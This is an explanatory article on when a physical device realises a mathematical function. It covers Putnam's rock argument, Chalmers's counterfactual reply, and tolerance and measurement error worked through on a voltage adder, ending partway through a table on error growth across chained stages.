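# When a physical device realises a mathematical function: measurement error, finite input ranges and real numbers

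## What it means to say that a device realises a function

A mathematical function is a rule that assigns exactly one output to each of its inputs. Addition, for example, assigns 12 to the pair 7 and 5. Engineers, computer scientists and neuroscientists often say that a physical thing computes a function, as when a calculator adds or a circuit compares two voltages. The function is exact and often covers infinitely many inputs, but the device has a limited range, and people can check its behaviour only with instruments that have errors. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what must be true for a device to match a function.

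The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* begins with the contrast between a calculator and a rock. When someone presses 7, plus, 5 and equals on the calculator, the display shows 12. The rock's atoms vibrate, it warms in the morning and cools at night, and over an hour it passes through an enormous number of physical states. If computing were only passing through states that someone can label with numbers, the rock would compute too. The question is therefore what the calculator has that the rock lacks.

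### Mappings and the commuting square

A physical state is a thing's condition at a given moment, including its voltages, temperatures and the positions of its parts. Physicists usually describe these quantities with real numbers, so even a small device has uncountably many possible states, while a decimal digit has only ten possible values. Relating the two requires a mapping, a rule that assigns abstract values to physical states. Part of the mapping is a grouping, which assigns many physical states to one abstract value, as when an engineer counts every voltage in a certain range as the digit 0.

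Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, give the example of a switch with two settings, where "up" stands for 0 and "down" for 1. The lever never rests at quite the same angle twice, so "up" already groups together many slightly different angles. A mechanism flips the switch whenever someone presses a button. This device realises NOT, the function that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. To check this, one can read off the starting digit, apply NOT on paper, and compare the result with the digit the switch shows after the device has run.

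| Starting position | Digit at the start | NOT of that digit | Position after the device runs | Digit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0 | 1 | down | 1 |
| down | 1 | 0 | up | 0 |

The third and fifth columns agree in both rows. Mathematicians draw this as a square, with the physical states along the bottom edge, the digits along the top, and the mapping running up both sides. The square commutes when applying the device and then the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping and then the function. If H is what the device does to a physical state p, R is the mapping and f is the function, this means that R(H(p)) = f(R(p)) for every state p in which the device may start.

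Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, build the grouping into this condition. If two physical states belong to the group for the same abstract value, the states they evolve into must also share a group. If two slightly different "up" positions led to different digits, the device would have no well-defined function on digits.

The mapping is a choice. Horsman and colleagues note that 1 for up and 0 for down would be just as valid. A device that realises NOT still does so after that swap, but the same is not true of some other functions. A spring that returns the switch to "up" from either setting realises the constant function 0 under the first mapping and the constant function 1 under the second. Any claim that a device realises a function therefore includes a mapping, even when nobody mentions it. On a calculator, for example, the manufacturer has printed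 the mapping on the keys.

Wolpert and Korbel add a restriction that people usually take for granted, that the mapping should not involve serious computation. If a user had to work out the sum before knowing which state to start the device in, the device could do nothing and still "produce" the right answer. Wolpert and Korbel therefore limit the computing time allowed for encoding the input and decoding the output.

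### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam proposed the oldest account of the match between device and computation in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. It requires little more than a mapping from the physical states of the system, or from groups of them, to the states in the computational description. The only other condition is that whenever the description has state s1 followed by state s2, a system in a physical state that maps to s1 goes on to a physical state that maps to s2.

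Putnam himself showed how easily a system can satisfy these clauses. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that fixes which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

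Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. The rock's total physical state is S0 at 12:00, S1 at 12:01, and so on up to S6. We define physical condition a as being in S0, S2, S4 or S6, and condition b as being in S1, S3 or S5. Over the six minutes, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock has "run" ABABABA.

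The recipe works for any automaton of this kind, however many states it has, and for any stretch of time. For an automaton that cycles through A, B and C, one would assign S0, S3 and S6 to A, S1 and S4 to B, and S2 and S5 to C.

Putnam's argument assumes that the rock never repeats a total state. If it were in the same state at 12:00 and 12:01, that state would have to count as both A and B, and the grouping would fail. Putnam defended this assumption by arguing that every such object receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks, which leave it slightly different at each moment. The argument also assumes that the automaton has no inputs or outputs. Putnam conceded that once it has them, one can no longer label things so freely, because a rock has nothing that could serve as a keyboard or a display. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system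 with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that the rock passes through the sequence but denies that this amounts to implementing the automaton. The simple mapping account covers only what happened between 12:00 and 12:06. Chalmers also requires the transitions to hold under counterfactual conditions, so that if the rock were in a state from group a, it would move to one from group b, however it had reached the first state. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because a cloud or a kick at 12:02 would have put it into a state that belongs to neither group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone reads the rising temperatures of a rock in the morning sun as 0, 1, 0, 1. If the rock were at the first of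 those temperatures in the evening, it might cool instead of warming to the second.

Putnam tried to show that each state of the rock determines the next. He argued that an all-knowing calculator could derive the rock's later states from its present state and the conditions at its boundary. But he let the calculator use the boundary conditions of the later interval too, and Chalmers objects that this gives it the answer it is supposed to derive.

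He also requires the device to cover every transition in the automaton's table. Suppose the table includes C → D and D → C, but this run never reaches C or D. Putnam's recipe then assigns no physical states of the rock to either, so it covers only the transitions in this run.

Chalmers shows that a fairly simple system can meet both of these conditions. The system has a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it has. [i, j] stands for clock state i and dial setting j. With the dial at 1, the system steps through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, and we can group these states to fit any run of the automaton. If the run leaves out some state of the automaton, we use the sequence that starts at [1,2] for it, then the one at [1,3] for the next missing state, until every state has a physical counterpart. All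 the transitions are then reliable, including those that never occur, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

Chalmers attributes this to how little structure such automata have. So he turns to machines whose states have separate parts, which he calls combinatorial-state automata. A state of such a machine is a list of components, like the digits in a calculator's memory, and the table fixes the next value of each component from the current values of the others and the input. To implement one, a device needs a distinct physical region for each component, and its transitions must match the table for every combination of values. Chalmers (2012) points out in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a machine with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, imposes at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ requirements on the transitions. There is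 no reason to think that a rock or a wall meets them.

This is enough to distinguish the rock from the calculator. The calculator has distinct regions that hold distinct digits, these regions affect one another in a regular way, and they would have done so for sums that nobody entered. For functions, the counterfactual condition is simply that the device must give the right output even for inputs that nobody tries.

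A machine in which every component copies the entire previous state, including all components and the input, would still satisfy Chalmers's definition, because its states never recur and one could label them at will. With three components, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so nobody will ever build one. Chalmers still thinks it should not count, but he leaves others to find a condition that excludes it. The requirement that components occupy distinct regions may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves the same item from place to place. Even a device without these problems implements several automata at once. Chalmers regards this as harmless, but Shagrir does not, and philosophers still disagree about whether anything makes one grouping of a device's states the correct one.

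*Measurement and computational skepticism* offers a different reply. It argues that reasoning like Putnam's would equally undermine assigning numbers to physical magnitudes, and treats this as a reductio ad absurdum of the sceptical argument. The parallel is a good one, because saying that a rod is two metres long also requires a mapping from matter to numbers, and nobody concludes that lengths are arbitrary. But the parallel also brings a complication, since measurements are never exact.

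### Why nobody observes the exact square

When a gear wheel with 40 teeth drives one with 20, the second shaft turns twice as far as the first. The function is f(x) = 2x, where x is the angle the first shaft turns. If the first shaft turns 30 degrees and a protractor on the second reads 60.3 degrees instead of 60, has the device failed to double the angle?

The reading alone cannot show whether the gears double the angle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as a mark on a scale, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object and normally includes an uncertainty, such as a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. If the protractor is accurate to half a degree, a reading of 60.3 gives an error interval from 59.8 to 60.8 degrees. This interval includes 60, so the gears may be doubling the angle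 exactly, but they may also be multiplying it by 2.01. The input of 30 degrees was also a reading, so it is uncertain too.

A reading can differ from the function's value for several reasons. Measurement error is the difference between the reading and the quantity being measured, as when the protractor is mounted off-centre. Device error is a consistent difference between the device's output and the function's value. For example, slack between the gear teeth might leave the second shaft a fifth of a degree behind every time. Noise is uncontrolled variation from one trial to the next. Vibration from a nearby motor, for example, can disturb the gears or the protractor.

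These errors need different remedies. Averaging many trials reduces the effect of noise but does not reduce a steady error. A second protractor of another make may expose a measurement error, but correcting a device error requires better gears. A single reading combines all these errors, and an experimenter needs a theory of the instrument to separate them. The encyclopedia's example is a measuring rod that lengthens as it warms. Experimenters correct for this with an equation for thermal expansion, and the correction has its own uncertainty. Close agreement between repeated readings does not prove that they are right, since they may all share the same bias.

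A device also works only over a limited range of inputs. The function 2x has a value for every real number, but a shaft that turns once a second would need nearly 10²⁰ years to reach 10³⁰ degrees, and a turn of a hundredth of a degree may be too small to take up the slack between the gear teeth.

Real numbers pose a further problem, because no protractor could distinguish 60 degrees from 60 degrees plus 10⁻³⁰, yet these are different values for the function. Many philosophers and scientists think the exact true value of a continuous quantity is unknowable. The philosopher Paul Teller goes further and denies that the quantities physicists usually measure have exact values. He points out that "the speed of sound in air" makes sense only if one idealises the air's composition, temperature and pressure. If Teller is right, the equation for the exact square has no exact physical value to describe,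 so the problem is more than our inability to check it. Chalmers argues more mildly that, because of noise, a physical system can implement a computation over continuous quantities only approximately.

Using digits avoids much of this. The two-setting switch can satisfy the square exactly at the level of 0 and 1, because small differences in the lever's angle don't change which group it belongs to. The angle still varies, though, and a lever that sticks halfway belongs to neither group.

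Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) observe in *When does a physical system compute?* that requiring the square to commute exactly is far stricter than anything scientists demand in practice. Experimenters only need the two routes to end close enough together for their purpose. An undergraduate measuring a well-studied superconducting device for an assignment can accept a looser match than a team trying to establish whether it has found the Higgs boson.

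A device realises a function when its measured outputs agree with the function's values within a stated tolerance over a stated range of inputs. The tolerance, usually written ε, is the largest mismatch that still counts as agreement. The admissible range is the set of inputs over which someone claims agreement. Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, proposed that a notion of this sort should replace talk of computation and implementation.

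The tolerance and the input range both matter, because a careless choice would let even a rock count as realising the function. Suppose the second shaft has rusted solid, so its output is always 0. If the tolerance is half a degree and the only inputs allowed are between 0 and a quarter of a degree, the rusted shaft still agrees with 2x to within the tolerance over the whole range.

### Functions and algorithms

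Whether a device realises a function depends only on its inputs and outputs, but whether it implements an algorithm also depends on the steps in between. Two calculators may realise multiplication on the same range of inputs, although one finds 12 × 13 by adding 12 to a running total thirteen times and the other looks the product up in a stored table. Only a device whose internal states correspond to the running totals 12, 24, 36 and so on up to 156 implements the first algorithm. Showing that a device does this requires checking a square for each step, as well as the one for the whole run.

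Chalmers describes a more extreme pair of automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out by exhaustive calculation whether the number is prime. It outputs 0 at every step and at the end, whatever the result, so nobody could tell the two apart from the outside.

If Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs were right, anything that realised the function would implement every algorithm for it, and the distinction between realising a function and implementing an algorithm would disappear. Chalmers rejects Putnam's original argument because the construction doesn't determine how the system would have responded to other inputs. But he finds that the argument nearly works with a small addition. If the device that always outputs 0 is given a dial and a record of every input it has received, each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. Those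 states can be grouped freely, so the device implements the prime tester under the definition for simple automata. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive, and it is his main reason, along with the clock and the dial, for requiring separate parts. A real prime tester has components that hold intermediate results and act on one another, which a list of past inputs lacks.

To test whether a device realises a function, one feeds it inputs from the admissible range and compares the readings with the function's values. Testing whether it implements an algorithm requires opening it and measuring quantities inside, each with its own error and its own grouping. Wolpert and Korbel discuss a case in which the inner correspondence is missing. Mathematicians have constructed idealised fluid flows in which a particle's path enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine, the standard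 abstract model of a computer, halts. The path therefore shows whether the machine halts, but provides no information about the states the machine passes through.

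## A voltage adder: one device measured with error

A voltage adder is a circuit designed to output a voltage equal to the sum of its two input voltages. In the usual design, each input drives a current through its own resistor. The currents merge at a junction, and an amplifier turns the merged current back into a voltage. This amplifier reverses the sign, so a second stage reverses it again. Sound engineers use circuits like this to mix signals from several microphones.

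Suppose an adder built from slightly mismatched resistors has a gain that is 0.1% too high, so inputs x1 and x2 produce an output of 1.001(x1 + x2). Its power supply limits the output to 8 V. To test whether the circuit adds, an experimenter has three voltmeters, one for each input and one for the output, each accurate to within 0.01 V.

### The largest mismatch

The experimenter can only compare readings. Call them X1, X2 and Y, and call the meters' errors e1, e2 and e3, so that X1 = x1 + e1 and so on. The output reading then differs from the sum of the input readings by

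Y − (X1 + X2) = 0.001(x1 + x2) + e3 − e1 − e2.

The term 0.001(x1 + x2) comes from the excess gain. It grows with the inputs and is about 0.008 V just before the output reaches its cap. The meters add at most 0.03 V, when the output meter reads 0.01 V too high and both input meters read 0.01 V too low. The largest possible mismatch is therefore 0.008 + 0.03 = 0.038 V. For example, inputs of 3 V and 4.99 V produce an output of about 7.998 V. If the meters show 2.99, 4.98 and 8.008 V, the output reading exceeds the sum of the input readings by 0.038 V.

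This holds only while the inputs add up to 8 V or less. With inputs of 5 V and 4 V, the output is still 8 V, which is 1 V too low. The admissible range should therefore contain only pairs of non-negative inputs that add up to at most 8 V. Since each input may be 0.01 V higher than its reading, a careful experimenter would keep the sum of the two readings at or below 7.98 V.

We can now write the definition of realisation as a formula. A device realises the function f over the admissible range A, within the tolerance ε, if for every input in A

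|Y − f(X1, X2)| ≤ ε,

whatever errors the meters make within their stated accuracy. With ε = 0.05 V, the circuit realises x1 + x2. With ε = 0.02 V it does not, because the meters' errors alone could exceed the tolerance. Tolerance and range also trade off against each other. At ε = 0.035 V the circuit still realises addition, but only for inputs that add up to 5 V or less.

Worst-case figures like these are cautious. If the three errors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01 V, they will rarely all be large and have the signs that produce the worst case. An experimenter who needs agreement in only 95% of trials could set the tolerance at about 0.025 V for the whole range. Readings can also agree more closely than the voltages they measure. If the readings match to within 0.05 V, the actual output voltage may be up to 0.08 V away from the true sum.

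### Other functions that fit

A tolerance allows the circuit to count as an adder in spite of its faults, but it also lets in other functions. Consider

x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(100 x1),

with x1 in volts and the angle in radians. This is the plain sum plus a ripple that repeats every 0.063 V and never exceeds 0.01 V. The readings differ from the plain sum by at most 0.038 V, so they differ from the rippled function by at most 0.048 V. At ε = 0.05 V the circuit realises both. It also realises every other function that stays within 0.012 V of the sum, including some that jump instead of varying smoothly, such as the sum rounded to the nearest 0.02 V.

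Whether addition is simpler than the rippled function depends on the quantities one starts with, so simplicity alone does not justify saying that the circuit adds, as most people still would. Let z = x1 + 0.01 sin(100 x1). As x1 rises, z never falls, so one could use z instead of volts as the scale for the first input. On that scale the rippled function is z + x2, and the plain sum has the complicated formula. There is still a good reason to prefer volts, because the laws of circuits take a simple form in them, but that reason relies on physics as well as simplicity.

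Physical theory does count against the ripple. The currents entering a junction must add up to the current leaving it, and the resistors and amplifier respond almost in proportion to their inputs, so nothing in the circuit could produce a response that repeats every 0.063 V. But the same theory also counts against the plain sum. It predicts 1.001(x1 + x2), which fits the readings better than addition does, with a largest mismatch of 0.030 V instead of 0.038 V.

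The theory has to cover the meters as well as the circuit. Horsman and colleagues illustrate this with the OPERA experiment, whose team announced in 2011 that it had found neutrinos travelling faster than light. The arrival times were wrong because someone had connected a cable in an unexpected way. If the adder's readings were off by 0.2 V, the experimenter would have to find out whether the adder or a meter was at fault.

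The adder's function is x1 + x2 and not 1.001(x1 + x2) because its designer specified addition, so the extra 0.1% counts as an error. In their 2026 paper, Horsman and colleagues distinguish science from engineering by what people correct when prediction and outcome disagree. A scientist corrects the model, while an engineer corrects the device. A physicist who found the adder without knowing its intended function would record a gain of 1.001, while its designer would replace a resistor.

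The circuit's use also favours the plain sum. Someone who connects two sensors to the circuit wants to know their total. The rippled function would serve just as well within the tolerance, but nobody wants to know its value. We can therefore choose the plain sum on the basis of design or use, but neither is a feature of the circuit itself, and a natural object may have no designer or user. Of these considerations, only physical theory applies to every device, and it favours a function that nobody intended.

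### Would better meters help?

If the tolerance stays the same, better meters still allow the rival functions, and even allow ones with larger ripples, because measurement error takes up less of the tolerance.

| Accuracy of each meter | Largest mismatch with x1 + x2 | Largest ripple certain to fit within 0.05 V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 V | 0.038 V | 0.012 V |
| 0.001 V | 0.011 V | 0.039 V |
| Perfect | 0.008 V | 0.042 V |

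Better meters help only if the experimenter also tightens the tolerance. With meters accurate to 0.0001 V and a tolerance of 0.0085 V, the plain sum still passes, with a largest mismatch of 0.0083 V. The function with a 0.01 V ripple now fails, for example near x1 = 0.047 V, where the output exceeds it by more than 0.009 V, but a function with a 0.0001 V ripple would pass. If the experimenter tightens the tolerance below 0.008 V, the plain sum that the designer intended fails when tested over the full input range, while 1.001(x1 + x2) still passes.

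One could avoid the tolerance by letting the readings define the function. Pérez Castillo (2026) does this for laboratory experiments in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*. A chemist had asked him whether "the solubility function" exists, given that measured solubility depends on the solvent, temperature, pressure and much else. He answers that it does, once the chemist has chosen a protocol, the background conditions and a rule for reporting the result. Together these assign a report to every admissible input, and any such assignment is a function.

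For the adder, the protocol might be to set both inputs in steps of 0.01 V, wait for the output to settle, and round its reading to two decimals. The function is then a table with 321,201 rows, one for each pair of inputs that adds up to at most 8 V. The circuit matches the table exactly, but only because the table records what the circuit did, so the match doesn't show whether the circuit adds. A repeated trial might also give 7.02 instead of 7.01, and then that row needs a distribution of reports, as Pérez Castillo allows.

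He also assumes that for every reproducible laboratory protocol there is a Turing machine that would give the same reports, though he says future physics could overturn this. The adder doesn't depend on this assumption, because a machine can store the 321,201 rows of its table. It matters for protocols with no limit on the number of inputs.

Pérez Castillo connects finite reports with real numbers through computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies which real numbers and functions a machine can approximate. A procedure computes a real number y if, for any whole number n, it returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of y. A voltmeter accurate to 0.01 V is good enough for n = 6, where the permitted error is about 0.016 V, but not for n = 7, where it is about 0.008 V. An experimenter could reach larger n for a while by using better meters, but the readings would approach 1.001(x1 + x2) rather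 than x1 + x2.

### Scheutz's replacement for "implementation"

The debate about whether rocks and walls compute led the philosopher and computer scientist Matthias Scheutz to the question of how physical systems realise functions. John Searle had claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Giunti (2017) considers Searle's and Putnam's arguments clearly flawed, but thinks they show the need for a precise account of realisation. Scheutz (1998) had already drawn a similar conclusion from his own construction in *Do Walls Compute After All?*

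Scheutz was criticising a definition by the philosopher Jack Copeland, which says that a thing computes a function if one can label its parts so that the description of a suitable machine and its algorithm is true of it. To exclude walls, Copeland required that nobody make up the labels after the event, and that the labelled description also be correct about what would have happened in other circumstances. Scheutz extended Putnam's theorem to automata with inputs. He divided time into intervals and treated whatever happened at the wall's surface during an interval as the next input, and the condition of its interior as the current state. He argued that, under this labelling, a wall satisfies Copeland's definition for any finite automaton.

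A PC differs from the wall because its manufacturer can state in advance the conditions under which it works, and within them it handles inputs that nobody has tried. Scheutz doubted that one could demand the right behaviour under other conditions, since a PC also stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field. He is right about the PC, but his labels cover only a single sequence of inputs, and he accepts that questions about other inputs make no sense for them. The adder is like the PC in this respect. It fails above 8 V, but we can know this beforehand and state it as an admissible range.

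In 1999 Scheutz proposed speaking of realised functions instead. He argued that no account can answer Putnam if it starts from the standard notions of computation and defines implementation by matching physical states to computational states one by one. He developed the notion of realising a function from physical theories and refined it step by step with practical constraints until he reached what he called a "digital system", a notion meant to pick out physical systems that people could use and perhaps even build.

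The change of starting point helps with devices like the adder, because physicists had laws relating its inputs to its output before anyone asked what it computes. If we begin instead with the states of an automaton, we must first decide which voltages count as which state, and Putnam's argument relies on our freedom to choose.

### Groupings from a physical theory

Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, offered a new definition of "implementation". In Shagrir's summary, Scheutz saw the grouping of physical states as the main problem, more important than what would have happened under other conditions. Without restrictions on grouping, even a simple system can seem to carry out a complex and infinite computation.

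Shagrir supports this with a result by Christopher Moore, who showed in 1990 how to embed a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, in the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors. The binary digits of the particle's position serve as the machine's tape. Measurement error limits how many of these digits an observer can read. If the particle moves within a metre and the observer's ruler is accurate to a millimetre, the observer can read only about ten digits of the infinite tape.

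Scheutz's remedy has two parts. One is that a claim about implementation must refer to an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already sorts physical states into types. A rock may have a very complex structure in quantum mechanics and a very simple one in a theory of ordinary solid objects, but in neither case may anyone invent new groups of physical states to support the claim.

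The other part concerns complexity. Given the groups that the theory supplies, each system has a characteristic automaton, which captures its whole causal structure at that level but not what its states are made of. The system implements another automaton only if that automaton is at most as complex as the characteristic one, which roughly means that every system that implements the characteristic automaton also implements the other.

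Scheutz based his definition on bisimulation, a notion from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, and can go on doing so from the states they reach. For example, a toggle with two states might output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a ring of four states might produce the same outputs. The toggle's two states can't map one to one onto the ring's four, but each system can match the other at every step, so they are bisimilar. The ring's causal structure has more parts, but it implements the same computation. Scheutz concluded that a system's causal complexity can differ from its computational complexity.

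Requiring groups from circuit theory would exclude most of the arbitrary labels under which a wall counts as computing, but it wouldn't exclude the ripple in x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(100 x1). The inputs and output of this function are all voltages, and voltage is a quantity that circuit theory recognises. To exclude the ripple, we need the theory's laws about this circuit as well as its list of quantities. Those laws also exclude exact addition, so someone must still decide how large a departure from them to accept.

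### Squares that commute only approximately

Horsman, Stepney and their co-authors call their framework abstraction/representation theory. Its central question is when a physical system computes, and it requires the square to commute only closely enough for the purpose.

Whether the two routes around the square end close enough together also depends on how we measure the distance. For the adder, the natural measure is the difference in volts, but someone might care about the percentage error instead. At a sum of 8 V, a mismatch of 0.038 V is less than half a percent. At a sum of 0.1 V, the meters alone can cause a mismatch of 30%. A tolerance of 1% would therefore exclude the bottom of the range, where the adder can still meet a tolerance set in volts.

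For Horsman and colleagues, computing means using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To add 2.5 and 3.1, someone sets the inputs to 2.5 V and 3.1 V, lets the circuit settle and reads a number close to 5.6. The person must have a theory of the device that has passed tests in relevant situations, because the adder is meant for sums that nobody has checked. They also need a way to encode the numbers as voltages and decode the result, and an operation that the device performs. Finally, the corresponding squares must commute closely enough.

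This makes computing a narrower notion than realising a function. An adder that runs in an empty laboratory still realises addition on its range, but according to Horsman and colleagues it is not computing, because nobody encodes or decodes anything. They compare it to Egyptian hieroglyphs before scholars deciphered the Rosetta Stone, when the symbols could potentially communicate something but did not because nobody could read them. They argue that whether someone is encoding and decoding is a matter of fact, which an observer can investigate, for example by watching a student use a calculator.

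Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, objects that this theory places no restriction on what can represent what. In his view, this leaves the theory open to the simple-mapping objection and to the conclusion that everything computes. Horsman and colleagues reject that conclusion and rely on the encoder and decoder to prevent it. Dehghani wants the physical dynamics to prevent it instead. He keeps the commuting square and adds conditions about noise.

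In the approximate version of his condition, the two routes must end at most ε apart for every physical state in a set U, the admissible range. He insists that anyone making such a claim must specify U, since ordinary computers also work only within certain ranges of temperature, voltage and noise. A claim may also be limited in time, for example to the next fifty steps.

Dehghani's condition concerns the states themselves, so meter errors do not affect it, and the adder satisfies it for addition with ε = 0.008 V. The largest mismatch that an experimenter might see in the readings is 0.038 V. A better meter would change what people can establish about the adder without changing the adder itself.

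Dehghani also proves that if the transitions respect the grouping exactly, only one abstract transition fits. With a tolerance, more than one can fit, as the ripple shows. Using abstract values that are few and far apart can make the transition unique again. Simply dividing the voltages into bands is not enough. If the bands are 0.1 V wide, inputs of 0.02 V and 0.03 V give about 0.05 V, in the lowest band, while inputs of 0.08 V and 0.07 V give about 0.15 V, in the next one. All four inputs are in the lowest band, so the input bands don't determine the output band.

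Dehghani therefore requires the regions that represent different abstract values to be more than twice the physical uncertainty apart. The device must also take each region to the right successor with high probability despite noise. We can arrange this for the adder by allowing only inputs within 0.2 V of a whole number. If the two whole numbers add up to at most 8, the output reading lies within 0.42 V of their sum, and rounding gives the right answer. The plain sum and the rippled function agree on whole numbers after rounding, so we no longer have to choose between them. However, the resulting function is much smaller. It covers only 45 pairs of numbers, and an input of 2.5 V no longer represents any value.

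### Does a steam engine's governor compute?

Horsman and colleagues apply their theory to the centrifugal governor, which philosophers have often cited as an example of a device that does not compute. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang from arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the load increases, the engine slows, the balls drop, and a linkage opens the steam valve, which brings the speed back up. When the engine runs too fast, the balls rise and the linkage closes the valve.

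The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that the mind might work by continuous physical interaction rather than computation. The angle of the arms depends on the engine's speed, but he denied that it represents the speed, because correlation alone does not make one thing represent another. He added that the steam supply is already changing while the arms are still falling, so the governor does its most important work when angle and speed do not correspond in any simple way. His suggested test for representation was to ask whether describing the system in terms of representations helps to explain it.

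Horsman and colleagues reply that it does help. The height of the collar that the arms move stands for the engine's speed, which explains why engineers designed the linkage as they did. The governor compares this height with a preset one and adjusts the valve according to the difference. A digital thermostat does the same with temperatures, and it plainly computes. To fit feedback into their framework, Horsman and colleagues unroll it into a series of short cycles, each with its own square. The squares commute only approximately because the engine's speed keeps changing while the balls move. Horsman and colleagues accept this error as long as it is small enough for the governor to keep the engine under control.

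The theory also needs someone or something to encode and decode. Horsman and colleagues assign this role to the engine, as a stand-in for the engineer who designed it. They conclude that every control system computes, including an old car heater whose driver keeps turning the knob. In that case the driver is the computer and the heater is the user. They admit that this may seem somewhat counter-intuitive.

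The objection that the theory admits too much is most convincing here. If an engine can stand in for its engineer, the float that shuts off the water in a toilet cistern also computes. The theory still excludes a rock, because nobody designed it to regulate anything. But the requirement of a user, which was supposed to separate computing from ordinary physical change, now excludes very few devices designed to regulate something. Dehghani is stricter. He notes that feedback occurs throughout nature, for example in chemical oscillators, and does not think feedback alone makes a system compute. To compute, a system must have an internal state that selects which operation it performs next, and its transitions must also preserve an abstract process.

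Whether the governor realises a function is a much easier question. For light arms that pivot on the spindle, the cosine of the steady angle is g/(ω²l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω the speed of rotation and l the length of the arms. With arms 30 cm long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 revolutions per minute and 68 degrees at 90. Below about 55 revolutions per minute the arms hang straight down, so the admissible range has a natural lower limit. While the speed is changing the arms lag behind, so the tolerance must be larger. Van Gelder could accept all of this, because he objects to the claim that the angle represents the speed.

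### Who sets the tolerance?

If ε depends on the problem, then whether a device realises a function depends, in one sense, on what people want from it. A teacher who demonstrates the adder to a class may accept a tolerance of 0.05 V. A technician who wants to calibrate other instruments with it may need 0.001 V, and for that purpose it is not an adder. But the smallest tolerance at which the circuit realises addition is the same for both of them. With the given meters, it is 0.035 V for sums up to 5 V, 0.038 V for sums up to 8 V, and 1.03 V for sums up to 9 V.

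Whether a device realises a function is therefore relative to a tolerance and a range, much as speed is relative to a frame of reference. Once the tolerance, range and mapping are stated, whether the device meets the condition is a matter of fact. The danger is that people leave them unstated or choose them after seeing the results. For example, someone who widens the tolerance to 1.03 V afterwards can claim that the adder handles 5 + 4.

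Purpose matters more in choosing between functions that pass the same test. Physical theory rules out the ripple, but only the designer's intention or the user's needs favour exact addition over a gain of 1.001. Shagrir points out that computer scientists may freely appeal to such intentions and needs. They group physical states to suit their goals, and they prefer devices that are easy to build and use. Functionalists, who hold that a thing has a mind because of its functional organisation, cannot do the same. Goals and purposes are among the things they hope to explain, so using them to decide which function a brain realises would be circular.

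In some systems, the next component can set a tolerance for error, regardless of anyone's purposes. If the adder's output feeds a part that reacts only to differences of 0.1 V or more, an error of 0.01 V usually has no effect on what happens next. This tolerance depends on how the parts are built, and an investigator can measure it.

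## A chain of components: how errors grow and how logic gates stop them

To add three voltages, an engineer can connect the output of one adder to an input of another. Suppose both adders are like the one described above, with a gain that is 0.1% too high, and the inputs are 4 V, 3.9 V and 0.08 V. The first adder outputs 7.908 V instead of 7.9 V. The second adds 0.08 V to this and applies its own excess gain, which gives 7.996 V instead of 7.98 V. The mismatch has doubled, from 0.008 V to 0.016 V. An experimenter also needs four meters, whose errors can add another 0.04 V, so the output reading may differ from the sum of the input readings by up to 0.056 V. At a tolerance of 0.05 V, each adder realises addition, but the pair does not realise the sum of three numbers.

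Most useful machines are chains or networks of parts that together should realise a composed function, in which one function is applied to the result of another. The two adders show that the whole machine may miss a tolerance that every part meets. How much worse the whole performs depends on what each part does to the errors it receives.

### How errors grow from stage to stage

*Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) calls a function c-sensitive if it multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most c. Doubling a number is 2-sensitive, and subtracting it from 1 is 1-sensitive.

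Suppose every stage in a chain should apply a function with sensitivity L, and that its output lies within δ of the function's value for the input it actually receives. Let E_k be the largest possible error after k stages. The next stage magnifies this error by at most L and adds at most δ of its own, so

E_(k+1) ≤ L·E_k + δ.

If the first input is exact, the error is at most δ after one stage, δ + Lδ after two, and δ + Lδ + L²δ after three. After n stages it is at most

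δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) = δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

When L = 1, the sum on the left has n equal terms, so the bound is nδ. These bounds assume that every intermediate voltage stays within the next stage's admissible range.

Kellison and Hsu apply the same reasoning to a program that computes a fourth power by squaring twice and rounding each time. Squaring doubles a small relative error. If each rounding adds a relative error of at most u, the second squaring doubles the first error to 2u and the second rounding adds u, for a total of 3u, which is what the formula gives for n = 2 and L = 2. They built a programming language that computes such bounds automatically. The result depends on using relative error, because squaring has no fixed sensitivity to absolute error. An error of 0.01 in x changes x² by about 0.02 near x = 1 and by about 0.16 near x = 8.

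The table shows what happens over ten stages. In the middle column, each stage adds an error of at most 10 mV. In the last column, each stage adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 mV.

| Gain of each stage | Largest error after ten stages | Standard deviation after ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 mV | 12 mV |
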